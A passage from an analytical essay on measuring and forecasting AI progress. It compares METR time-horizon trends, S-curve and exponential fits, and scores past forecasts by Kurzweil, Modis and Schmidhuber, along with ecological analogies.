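Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a stronger test because it judges each curve by its predictions. The analysts fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of a series and measured their errors over the following six months. They then added one more observation and repeated the process. They did this for four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and WeirdML V2 (a set of unusual machine-learning problems).

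The first three measures showed an acceleration. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted them best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Like the third era of Sevilla and colleagues, this division separates kinds of model that coexisted. It also has a plausible cause, since at about the same time developers began to use much more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the measures almost as well, so we can't tell from the data whether progress changed speed once or has been speeding up continuously.

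WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not particularly trained their models for these conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in the trend could easily go undetected. The other three measures consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The speed-up may therefore be smaller in other kinds of work.

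In *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) doubts that the capabilities index and METR's time horizon corroborate each other. People design benchmarks with current models in mind, so both measures could show the same false acceleration. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores account for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. One would expect a correlation that close if both measures track real ability, but also if they share a bias.

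### METR's doubling times

METR originally found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. In January 2026 it published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The new doubling times depend heavily on the start date chosen for the trend.

| Version and starting year | Doubling time | Growth per year |
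|---|---|---|
| Original, from 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Original, from 2024 | 4 months | 8-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, from 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The acceleration appears in both versions, but its size is uncertain. Moving the start from 2023 to 2024 more than doubles the estimated annual growth. When Epoch AI applied its breakpoint method to the original series, it dated the change to October 2024, six months later than in the capabilities index, and estimated a speed-up of only 40 percent. METR's March 2026 correction to its method lowered some recent horizons by up to 20 percent, but a change of that size would lengthen the 89-day doubling time by only a few days.

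A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, uses a growth rate of about tenfold a year, which falls between the last two rows, and argues that the faster era will be short. Its author expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budget while it is a small share, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large one. Epoch AI's notes suggest that this limit may be close, since they estimate that Grok 4's reinforcement learning used between a tenth as much computing power as its initial training and an equal amount. This forecast has an advantage over the era schemes because it names a cause that outsiders can try to measure.

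Others have asked whether another acceleration began in early 2026. Todd cautions in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the evidence from agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, is a single data point. An unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. Two or three strong releases can make any trend look steeper at the end, and a breakpoint search is least reliable there because the line fitted after the break has so little data. Epoch AI's search could not have found a break near the end because it left out the first and last tenth of the dates, on the assumption that no break fell near the edges.

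### An S-curve through the same horizons

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, by the Wharton team of Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani, interprets METR's data as the start of a plateau. Besides the model with separate terms for base models and reasoning, the team fitted a single logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 leading models. The curve's midpoint, where growth is fastest, was 6 June 2025, so on this fit growth was already slowing when the paper was published in February 2026. METR had also fitted a logistic curve, but its midpoint was far in the future.

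The two teams got such different answers partly because they measured errors differently. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in minutes. A 10 percent error is 16 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the newest model on their list, but half a minute for GPT-4, so after squaring it counts about 900 times as much for the newer model. Their curve therefore follows the last few models closely, and those happened to lie almost on a straight line. METR's exponential minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 percent error counts the same for every model. The single S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but only the S-curve was fitted to minimise that error.

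Their second model explains how a series of S-curves could look exponential. The horizon is the product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms are both logistic curves, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The base curve reaches its midpoint on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. As one technology matures, the next keeps the total growing, and progress levels off once the last one matures. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

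Ge and colleagues support this with a theorem about a simplified version, in which k logistic curves with evenly spaced midpoints are multiplied together. If σ stands for the logistic function and α for the spacing, the growth rate of the product is

growth rate = Σ [1 − σ(t − iα)], for technologies i = 1 to k

Each term falls from 1 towards 0 as its technology matures, so the total growth rate can only fall. The simplified version can thus produce a long, nearly exponential rise, but not the acceleration that METR measured in 2024. The fitted model can produce that acceleration because its reasoning term switches on only when reasoning models arrive. Another new technology could speed up growth again, and Ge and colleagues leave it to others to judge whether one is coming. They say they aim to show how fragile the exponential forecast is, and they still consider continued exponential growth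 plausible.

### What later models did to both curves

Ge and colleagues don't state a ceiling for the single S-curve, but it can be estimated roughly from METR's data. The models released on either side of the June 2025 midpoint, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 91 and 110 minutes, so the ceiling must be about twice that, or around 200 minutes.

One model's estimated horizon already exceeded the supposed ceiling when the paper came out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, five days after the newest model on the Wharton team's list, and METR estimated its horizon at 289 minutes. Opus 4.5 came out before the model that Astral Codex Ten cited against the curve. The estimate is not conclusive by itself because its range, 1.8 to 20.4 hours, includes the supposed ceiling.

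The S-curve's forecast missed by even more over the next few months. By April 2026 the longest horizon on METR's chart was roughly 17 hours, according to the website Globaia, which adds that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. Even half that would be more than twice the S-curve's ceiling. METR's original exponential was also too low. With a doubling time of seven months, the 162-minute horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have grown to about four and a half hours by then. The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so its forecast must also have been several times too low.

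These results count strongly against a plateau at three hours. They don't show that growth is exponential, because a logistic curve that levels off later, at a much higher ceiling, would also fit. Some of the increase may come from METR's new set of tasks, though a moderate revision is unlikely to account for a fourfold difference.

### The limits of METR's tasks

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, published in October 2026 by the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, is the most detailed check of the measurements themselves. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated this relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that difficulty rises by about the same amount with each doubling over most of the range, but hardly rises between 2 and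 30 minutes. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

The uneven scale is unlikely to have created the acceleration, even though leading models passed through the flat region in 2023 and 2024, just before and during the supposed break. Nguyen and Fithian's method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into minutes. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.996. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability on these tasks quite well, even where the figures in minutes are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Their corrections mainly affect models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, some of which move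 outside METR's original error ranges.

The human completion times are another weakness. METR usually had about four software engineers attempt each task and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It had no valid measurement for 29 percent of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead. All the tasks are also broadly related to software and can be scored automatically, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do any job that takes a person two working days.

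METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours. Few of them are clearly too hard for a model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks, so the model's estimated horizon depends on whether it succeeds at those few. METR's public chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, two months before the two-part S-curve and the original exponential begin to diverge. Extending the chart would require much longer tasks, which are expensive to build and to time. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the difficulty of such tasks should keep rising in proportion to the logarithm of the time people need. If difficulty again barely rises with task length beyond 30 hours, horizons could shoot up with little improvement in the models. If it rises more steeply there, the chart could level off while the models continue to improve at the same rate.

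## How the dated forecasts have turned out

New measurements can contradict a forecast of METR's time horizons within months. Forecasts of milestones take longer to test, and many are hard to score even after the date has passed. A fair score needs a dated claim, a description of the event written beforehand, and a judge who isn't the forecaster. It also needs a simple rival forecast, because some predictions come true only because almost anyone would have made them. For milestones, an obvious rival is that the next gap will be as long as the last one. The comparison can be written as

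skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of the rival)

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the rival scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

An independent judge can't reliably settle whether a forecast came true if the forecast defines the event vaguely. The evaluators of Japan's Fifth Generation project had a published timetable, but they still disagreed about whether the project had succeeded because they disagreed about its purpose.

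### Schmidhuber's radical change of 2015

Schmidhuber gave a date for the next radical change in computing but didn't say what the change would be. He also made a checkable prediction, that some computers would by then match the brain in raw computing power. The fastest supercomputer of 2015, China's Tianhe-2, ran at about 3 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, three times Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. This prediction came true, but he based it on Moore's law and could have made it without any milestones.

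The main forecast has several possible matches. AlexNet won an image-recognition contest in autumn 2012, the transformer appeared in June 2017, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Schmidhuber allowed an error of just over 10 percent in his longer history. Ten percent of the 25 years between 2015 and 2040 is two and a half years, so AlexNet and the transformer both fall just inside the margin.

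If either of them counts, the forecast has a skill of about 0.9 relative to the rival forecast that the 50-year gap would repeat. If only ChatGPT counts, the skill is about 0.5. If nothing since the Web has been radical enough to count, the forecast is already more than eleven years late and its skill is at most about 0.1.

Schmidhuber left even the transistor off his list as predictable progress, which suggests a strict standard. AlexNet might not meet that standard, since it applied an older kind of neural network to more data with faster chips. A looser standard could admit AlexNet and make the forecast come true, but it would then be hard to exclude the transistor. With the transistor included, the gaps between events no longer halve as the forecast assumes.

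The halving rule puts the next two changes around mid-2027 and late 2033. The first is less than a year away, so someone can still write down beforehand what would count as a change.

### Modis's missing milestones

In his 2022 paper, Modis extended two curves from the 28 canonical milestones, the last of which was the Internet.

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
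| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

Modis reported that none of the five milestones in the exponential column had appeared, and he took this as confirmation of the logistic curve. He had made the same argument in a shorter update two years earlier, using the three milestones then overdue.

The exponential forecast did even worse than the table shows. Its predicted gaps between milestones shrink so quickly that infinitely many should have occurred by the end of 2021, which is false under any definition of a milestone.

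But Modis had fitted that curve himself, so its failure doesn't refute the people he was arguing with. Kurzweil's date was 2045. The hyperbola that others fitted to the same milestones reaches infinity in 2029, and puts the first milestones after the Internet in about 2012, 2020 and 2024, with another due in 2026. The first three could be matched with AlexNet, GPT-3 and o1, all of which Baciak and colleagues use as boundaries in their own scheme. However, a strict judge would call these three steps in the development of one technology, none comparable to the Internet.

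In his 2025 study, Modis changed the record by naming AI in 2023 as the next milestone, ten years before the logistic date of 2033. He had mentioned AI in his 2022 paper, but only as part of a list. He suggested there that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, together with a human mission to Mars. He also remarked that some scientists might find Boyer's two future milestones, environmental devastation and the disappearance of humans, a better match for 2033 and 2078 than a singularity. The forecast is not well defined, because either a Mars landing or an environmental disaster could fulfil it.

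The accuracy of each curve's forecast depends on which event counts as the next milestone after the Internet. The table shows each forecast's error in years for three choices of that event.

| Rule | Forecast | AI, dated 2023 | Transformer, 2017 | Smartphones, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential fit | 2009 | 14 too early | 8 too early | 2 too late |
| Hyperbola | 2012 | 11 too early | 5 too early | 5 too late |
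| Half the last gap | 2018 | 5 too early | 1 too late | 11 too late |
| Logistic fit | 2033 | 10 too late | 16 too late | 26 too late |
| Same gap again | 2040 | 17 too late | 23 too late | 33 too late |

If AI is dated to 2023, as Modis prefers, the logistic curve is more accurate than the exponential, and its skill relative to the simple rival forecast is about 0.4. If AI is dated to the transformer instead, the exponential is closer. If smartphones count as a milestone, the exponential is off by two years and the logistic curve by 26. If nothing since the Internet qualifies, nobody can score the logistic forecast until 2033. Modis both made the forecast and judged its outcome, and his judgment changed within about three years.

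The early arrival of AI also moved the later dates. The forecast for the milestone after AI moved from 2078 in the old table to 2052 in the new one, and the forecast for the following milestone moved from 2146 to 2092. The 2078 forecast was therefore replaced about half a century before anyone could test it. The new date is almost the same as the simple rival's, since repeating the 28-year gap between the Internet and AI gives 2051. A milestone in about 2052 would therefore be little evidence for the S-curve.

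### Doomsday and world population

The population Doomsday that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot forecast in 1960 falls on 13 November 2026. As of early October, the forecast will clearly fail. The world has about 8.3 billion people, and that number is growing by less than 1 percent a year.

A population curve can be scored year by year, unlike a list of milestones. The table compares the rounded version of their formula with a simple baseline of 2 percent annual growth from 3 billion people in 1960. All figures are in billions.

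| Year | Hyperbola | 2 percent a year | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 1990 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 13.4 | 8.1 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 35.8 | 9.8 | 7.8 |

The hyperbola was accurate to within a few percent after ten years and about 13 percent too high after thirty, but it was useless after that. Its growth rate is 1/(2026 − t), which is 1.5 percent a year in 1960, 2.8 percent in 1990 and nearly 17 percent in 2020. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and then fell, as families in most of the world had fewer children. The simple alternative was also too high, but by 2020 its error was about 2 billion people, compared with 28 billion for the hyperbola.

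The early accuracy supports Ord's view that a hyperbola can be useful over a limited range, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the end date. A forecaster who checked the curve in 1970 or even 1980 would have found that it still looked good and had little warning of how far it would miss.

An S-curve has done better on population. Modis fitted one to the figures since 1950 and projected 9.0 billion people in 2040, close to the United States Census Bureau's projection of 9.17 billion. But he made that fit decades after the growth rate had begun to fall, so the data already showed the bend.

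### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Kurzweil has the longest record of any of these forecasters. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. They range from computer hardware to privacy and war, and most are unrelated to his milestone chart. The record therefore tests his judgement about technology as well as his law of accelerating returns.

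By Kurzweil's own count, either 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 were right (94 percent) or 127 of 147 were (86 percent). Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked volunteers to grade each as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine people responded, one of whom graded all 172. Of all their judgements, 42 percent were true or weakly true and 46 percent were false or weakly false. Giving each volunteer equal weight changed these percentages very little.

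A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, was harsher, rating 30 percent of the predictions true to some extent and 57 percent false to some extent. Armstrong had first assessed ten randomly chosen predictions himself and found five true to some extent, four false and one impossible to classify. He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment".

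Part of the disagreement comes from how the graders split the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list counts this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, then wondered whether the second deserved any credit. Splitting can also lower a score, because a forecaster who makes one wrong assumption and lists four consequences of it can be marked wrong five times.

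Readers who commented on the results also asked what Kurzweil should be compared with. Armstrong argued that even 30 percent was far better than chance, because many of the predictions were specific. But chance is a very weak baseline. It would be better to compare Kurzweil's predictions with those another well-informed person made in 1999, or with a record of which of his predictions ordinary readers believed at the time. The exercise included neither comparison, so the percentages don't measure skill in the sense defined above.

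Kurzweil's clearest success was a forecast about a definite event. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would beat the human chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

### His predictions for 2019, and the late arrivals

Thirty-four volunteers graded 105 statements from Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, making 3,078 judgements in total. They did the grading in 2020 but were instructed to judge the world as it was in 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports 12 percent true, 12 percent weakly true, 10 percent undecided, 15 percent weakly false and 52 percent false. The share graded true or weakly true fell from 42 percent for the ten-year predictions to 24 percent for the twenty-year ones, and the share graded false or weakly false rose from 46 to 67 percent.

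The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five statements, and graded all five false. All five were about virtual reality or realistic remote presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, or a convincing artificial sense of touch, so Kurzweil's overestimate of one technology counted against him several times. The statement with the best grade was that the human underclass would still be an issue. The second best, which was more impressive for 1999, was that people would try to protect their privacy with almost unbreakable encryption, but privacy would remain a major political issue, with a database somewhere recording nearly every move a person made.

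Some predictions came true soon after their deadline. Kurzweil expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote by 2019, and the pandemic made them so in 2020, at least for a while. The technology had been good enough for years, but people hadn't wanted to use it that way. Nobody could have predicted when that would change by extrapolating computing power.

Kurzweil's defenders say that he is usually right about the direction and too optimistic about the date. The second assessment mentioned a suggestion that many of his failed 2009 predictions had come true by 2020, but it did not regrade the earlier list. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay marking twenty years since his book, reports this suggestion as a finding. The suggestion could be tested on the 2019 list, most of which should be true in 2029 if Kurzweil is always ten years too early, or in 2039 if things take twice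 as long as he expects.

Late predictions may not deserve much credit. A commenter on Armstrong's results thought it unfair to mark Kurzweil wrong on solar power, which he expected to become competitive in about 2010 and which did so in Spain in 2012. Two years is a small error for most purposes, but by Kurzweil's own account the date is the valuable part of a forecast. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reports that he began studying rates of technical change because technology companies often build what they intended but fail due to bad timing. Most technologies also stay once they arrive, so nearly any list of predicted inventions will look better if the judge waits long enough.

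### Measured tests of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's forecasts of computing speed per dollar test his law more directly than the lists do. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, data in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, show that it bought about a hundredth of that in 2023. That is a delay of almost seven years if speed per dollar doubles every year and about thirteen if it doubles every two. He forecast 10²⁶ for the mid-2040s. According to the essay, 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ is much more likely, which would make his forecast too high by a factor of at least ten billion.

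The essay also looks at productivity, a broad measure of how much an economy gets out of its resources. American productivity rose by 112 percent between 1950 and 1984 but only by 73 percent between 1985 and 2019. If the rate of technical progress had doubled every decade, as Kurzweil estimated in 2001, productivity should have grown much faster in the second period. A defender could reply that productivity figures miss much of the value of free digital services. The essay overstates the slowdown when it claims that growth slowed between any two consecutive periods of equal length, because it also describes a temporary pickup that began in the late 1990s. Still, nothing in the figures resembles a doubling every decade.

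### The bet on 2029

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil still predicts human-level AI by 2029 and a merger of people and machines by 2045. In May 2026, La Nación reported in *Es científico, trabajó en Google y predice que en 2029 los humanos* that he now thinks human-level AI may arrive before 2029.

This forecast has a proper test because Kurzweil bet on it. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor took the other side, wagering that no machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet. The stake, which *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts at $20,000, will go to a charity the winner chooses.

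The rules, which Kurzweil (2002) sets out in *A wager on the Turing test*, are stricter than those of most Turing tests. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours per candidate, which makes 24 hours of conversation. The computer then has to do two things:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human; and
- get a median rank for humanness at least as high as those of two of the three people.

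A session consists of at least three such trials, though the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. The second condition is demanding enough that even a perfect imitation of a person could fail a trial. If the judges couldn't tell the four candidates apart, the computer would finish in the top two about half the time, or somewhat more often counting ties.

A committee of three appoints the judges and settles the details. Kurzweil and Kapor, or people they name, hold two of the seats and together choose the third member. The forecast they bet on meets the conditions for a fair score better than any other by Kurzweil, Modis or Schmidhuber, because it has a deadline and a written definition of success, and Kurzweil doesn't control the verdict.

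The committee does not appear to have held an official session yet, and claims of success elsewhere don't settle the bet. In 2014, the makers of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman announced that it had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil himself rejected the claim, even though accepting it would have suited him, and predicted a long period of dubious announcements. Rao (2026) reports in *AI has passed the Turing test* that two language models have now convinced people that they were human. Rapaport (2026) describes a three-way dispute over whether such models have passed and are intelligent, have passed without being intelligent, or haven't passed.

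In October 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020), which is about this bet, gave Kurzweil an 85 percent chance of winning. On a related question, about when an AI will pass a long test with well-informed judges who try to expose it, the median forecast was May 2029.

If he wins, the forecast will be impressive, because few people expected anything of the kind when he made it. But a win would be better evidence of his judgment than of his method, since the hardware is well behind his schedule and today's chatbots learned to imitate people from enormous quantities of text, not from the brain scans he was counting on. A win also would not establish the broader claim that AI will match people at everything by 2029, because the test covers only conversation by text.

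### How accurate trend forecasts usually are

One way to judge whether these errors are large is to compare them with the errors forecasters make when they have good data and a simple rule. Researchers study such errors by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the early part of a record and testing it on the rest.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared how accurately six formulas predicted the costs of 62 technologies. The most accurate was Wright's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. A general form of Moore's law, by which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was nearly as good. The two are hard to tell apart because production also tends to grow exponentially. Measured on a logarithmic scale, the square root of the error grew linearly with the forecasting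 horizon, at about 2.5 percent a year, so the error itself grew at an increasing rate.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide a forecast's range should be, and tested the answer on 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, so that each year's change is the average change plus a random shock. In simplified form, with independent shocks,

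variance of the error = K² · (h + h²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, h is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past years used to estimate the trend. The first term in the bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from small errors in the estimated trend, which matter more further ahead. If K is 0.15 and the forecaster has 20 years of data, the typical error is a factor of about 1.2 after one year, 1.8 after ten years and 2.6 after twenty. Kurzweil's hundredfold miss on computing per dollar would be far outside that range, although the price of computing power probably varies more than the costs in this example.

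Hindcasting works for technology costs because they are recorded every year, so nobody has to decide later which years were important. A rough version is possible with milestones. From the wheel and writing onward, the gaps between Modis's canonical milestones are 2,470, 997, 901, 316, 123, 50 and 45 years, and the arrival of AI adds a gap of 28 years. Predicting that each gap will be half the previous one gives an average error of about a factor of 1.4, compared with about 1.9 for predicting that each gap will equal the previous one.

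The halving rule has some skill on this list. The test overstates its accuracy, though, because the compilers of the list knew the whole sequence, and people proposed halving after noticing that the gaps shrink. Even this understated error is large in practice. A factor of 1.4 in either direction turns the 28 years since the Internet into anything from 20 to 40 years.

Recent forecasts of measured AI progress have been easier to score. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, included numerical predictions for that year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared them with the results and found that progress on the measured quantities had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. The forecasters graded their own work, as Kurzweil did, but they reported a shortfall. Critics can also recalculate a ratio of two growth rates more easily than they can settle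 whether the transformer was as important as the Web. Two forecasts of a slowdown, Jin and colleagues' count of notable systems and the Wharton team's S-curve, were also easier to check, and new data tested them within two years.

The scorecard gives the position in early October 2026.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome so far | Could it be judged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber: next radical change in computing | 2015 | Several candidates, no agreed event | No, he didn't define the event |
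| Schmidhuber: the change after that | Mid-2027 | Open | Only if someone defines it first |
| Modis: five milestones on the exponential fit | 2009–2021 | None, by his count in 2022 | The end of the curve yes, single dates no |
| Modis: next milestone on the logistic fit | 2033 | He counted AI in 2023 | Only by his own ruling |
| Von Foerster and colleagues: infinite population | 13 November 2026 | About 8.3 billion, growing by under 1 percent a year | Yes, wrong |
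| Kurzweil: 172 statements | 2009 | 42 percent of grades true or weakly true, 46 percent false or weakly false | Partly, with no rival forecast |
| Kurzweil: 105 statements | 2019 | 24 percent true or weakly true, 67 percent false or weakly false | Partly, with no rival forecast |
| Kurzweil: 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 | About 2020 | About a hundredth of that in 2023 | Yes, wrong |
| Kurzweil: a machine passes the Turing test | End of 2029 | Open, apparently no official session yet | Yes, under the rules of the bet |
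| Jin and colleagues: 191 new notable systems | 2024–2025 | 193 counted | Yes, though the count may change |
| Wharton S-curve: horizons level off near 200 minutes | From mid-2025 | About 17 hours by April 2026 | Yes, wrong |
| *AI 2027*: measured progress during its first year | 2025 | About 65 percent of the predicted pace | Yes, by its own forecasters |

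## Whether the analogies with natural science hold

A forecast can miss its date even if it uses the right kind of curve, or come true by luck. A theory that explains the curve's shape would help to tell these cases apart. Milestone forecasters have borrowed theories from ecology, palaeontology, thermodynamics and the physics of fracture. In its own field, each theory links a pattern to a mechanism that scientists can study directly. The same explanation applies to AI only if AI has an equivalent mechanism, and forecasters can use it only if someone can measure that mechanism. Even then, a theory may explain why change comes in bursts or levels off without predicting when.

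### Logistic growth and its ceiling

In ecology, the logistic equation describes a population that shares a limited resource. The number of animals N changes at the rate

dN/dt = k · N · (1 − N/L)

While food is plentiful, the population N grows at a rate proportional to its size because every animal can breed. As N approaches the ceiling L, each animal gets less food and fewer young survive, until births only replace deaths. A biologist can test this explanation by doubling the food in a laboratory culture. If food is the limiting resource, the population should level off at about twice its former size. An ecologist who knows the food supply and how much each animal eats can estimate L before growth slows.

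Modis gives two reasons why complexity should grow in the same way. Complexity breeds more complexity, as rabbits breed more rabbits, and too many connections eventually make a system less adaptable. The biologist Stuart Kauffman called this overconnection a "complexity catastrophe". It could in principle set a ceiling on complexity, but to locate that ceiling Modis would need to know how densely human society is connected and at what density the harm begins. He measures neither, so his ceiling comes only from the curve he fits to the gaps between milestones.

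Chips and electricity can't explain the ceiling in a running total, though they look like better candidates because nobody can train a model without them. A field that grows enough grass each year for 1,000 rabbits can keep only 1,000 alive at a time. Jin and colleagues count every famous AI system ever built, so nothing leaves their count. If the supply of chips and electricity stopped growing, developers might release the same number of systems every year, and the total would keep rising. At the 96 systems a year that the fitted curve implies for 2025, the total would pass the curve's ceiling of 1,743 in about 2034.

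A running total stops rising only if developers use something up for good. They don't use up data, because the same text can train any number of models, but they might use up ideas. If deep learning allows only a limited number of advances, the yearly count should eventually fall towards zero as researchers find them. Jin and colleagues' forecast that the present wave will fade unless a new theory arrives seems to assume something like this. But nobody knows how many advances remain, so a forecaster can't calculate the ceiling in advance.

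A shortage of chips or power could more easily limit what AI systems can do, but that limit would rise as engineers learned to use the same resources more efficiently. Heylighen calls this "ephemeralization", Buckminster Fuller's word for doing more and more with less. He estimates that a letter carried by horse conveyed about 0.03 bits per second, while the best fibre-optic cables carry billions, roughly a 100-billion-fold increase in 200 years. A limit on communication calculated from the number of available horses would have been far too low.

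With a moving ceiling, the logistic equation can produce a completely different forecast. Heylighen describes a model of world population by Korotayev and others in which technology, T, raises the number of people that the Earth can support:

dN/dt = a · (b·T − N) · N

dT/dt = c · N · T

The first equation is logistic growth with a ceiling of b·T. In the second, technology grows faster when there are more people to invent things and more existing technology to build on. If the population stays close to its ceiling, N is approximately b·T, and so

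dN/dt ≈ b · dT/dt = b·c·N·T ≈ c·N²

This law produces the hyperbola in the Doomsday forecast. The same ecological equation can lead to a plateau if the ceiling stays fixed, or to a singularity if the ceiling rises with technology. Modis's principle that all natural growth is logistic therefore doesn't settle his disagreement with Kurzweil.

According to Heylighen, the model accounts for more than 99 percent of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962. It failed after that because people began to have smaller families, even though food and technology were still becoming more plentiful. So population growth, one of Modis's main examples, slowed for a reason the logistic equation leaves out.

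Growth can also pause and resume. *Punctuated evolution due to delayed carrying capacity* (2009), a mathematical study of logistic growth, lets a population's past size affect its present ceiling. The population can then grow in steps, stagnating after each rise. With other settings, the equations produce repeated ups and downs or a catastrophe at a finite date. In *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), a simulation of connected technologies, a technology that has stagnated can start growing again when others develop. Fast growth combined with slow diffusion between technologies made the whole network stagnate earlier and at a lower level. A forecaster using such a model to predict when AI will pause would have to measure the delays or the rates of diffusion, which can't be inferred from the height of the curve so far.

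### Punctuated equilibrium in fossils

Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould proposed punctuated equilibrium in 1972 to explain why many species appear in the fossil record, change little for millions of years and then disappear, with few intermediate forms. They argued that most change happens when a small population becomes isolated from the rest of its species and evolves into a new one. This may take thousands of years, which is a short time in the geological record, and it happens in a small area, so few intermediate forms leave fossils.

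Palaeontologists have since found many examples of long stasis, and *Punctuated evolution due to delayed carrying capacity* calls the pattern well documented. They have also found species that changed gradually. They still disagree about how common each pattern is, what keeps a species stable and how much change occurs when new species form. The theory is compatible with natural selection, but Eldredge and Gould gave no rule for predicting when a species will produce a new one. One species may last for one million years and another for ten million.

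A related theory from physics makes this irregularity less surprising. Bak and Boettcher, in *Self-Organized Criticality and Punctuated Equilibria*, argue that many systems, including living species and the Earth's crust, evolve towards a critical state in which a small disturbance can set off a change of almost any size. Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes strike a region, but they can't predict the date of the next one. If AI behaved this way, a forecaster could expect more upheavals but couldn't say when they would come.

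Technology also lacks some of the conditions in Eldredge and Gould's explanation. Genetic mutations arise whether or not they would be useful, whereas engineers try to solve particular problems. Animals inherit nearly all their genes from their parents, but engineers can borrow from any line of technology. Researchers designed the transformer to translate text, and others soon used it for images and proteins. When ideas spread this freely, no group of systems stays isolated for long. Baciak and Cellucci, who divide the history of AI into geological eras, acknowledge that deliberate design and economic pressure differ from natural selection.

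Solé and colleagues identify another difficulty: artefacts have no equivalent of a genome from which a historian could reconstruct their ancestry. The same paper cites Eldredge's own work on the history of the cornet, a brass instrument, as an example of research that found interesting similarities between biological and cultural change, but also deep differences.

Baciak and Cellucci suggest a counterpart to isolated habitats. Governments want AI they can control, and different national requirements could favour different models. In their formula, a model's fitness is a weighted average of its capability, trustworthiness, affordability and compliance with such requirements, with weights that vary from place to place. They propose estimating the weights from procurement data but haven't done so. Even with good estimates, the formula would explain why countries use different models, but not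 why AlexNet appeared in 2012 or the transformer in 2017.

Chinese companies now time their releases to the Spring Festival, and Baciak and Cellucci also describe the resulting bursts of activity as consistent with punctuated equilibrium. Because the companies chose those dates, the bursts are not evidence of a process like the formation of species.

### Bursts in measured technology

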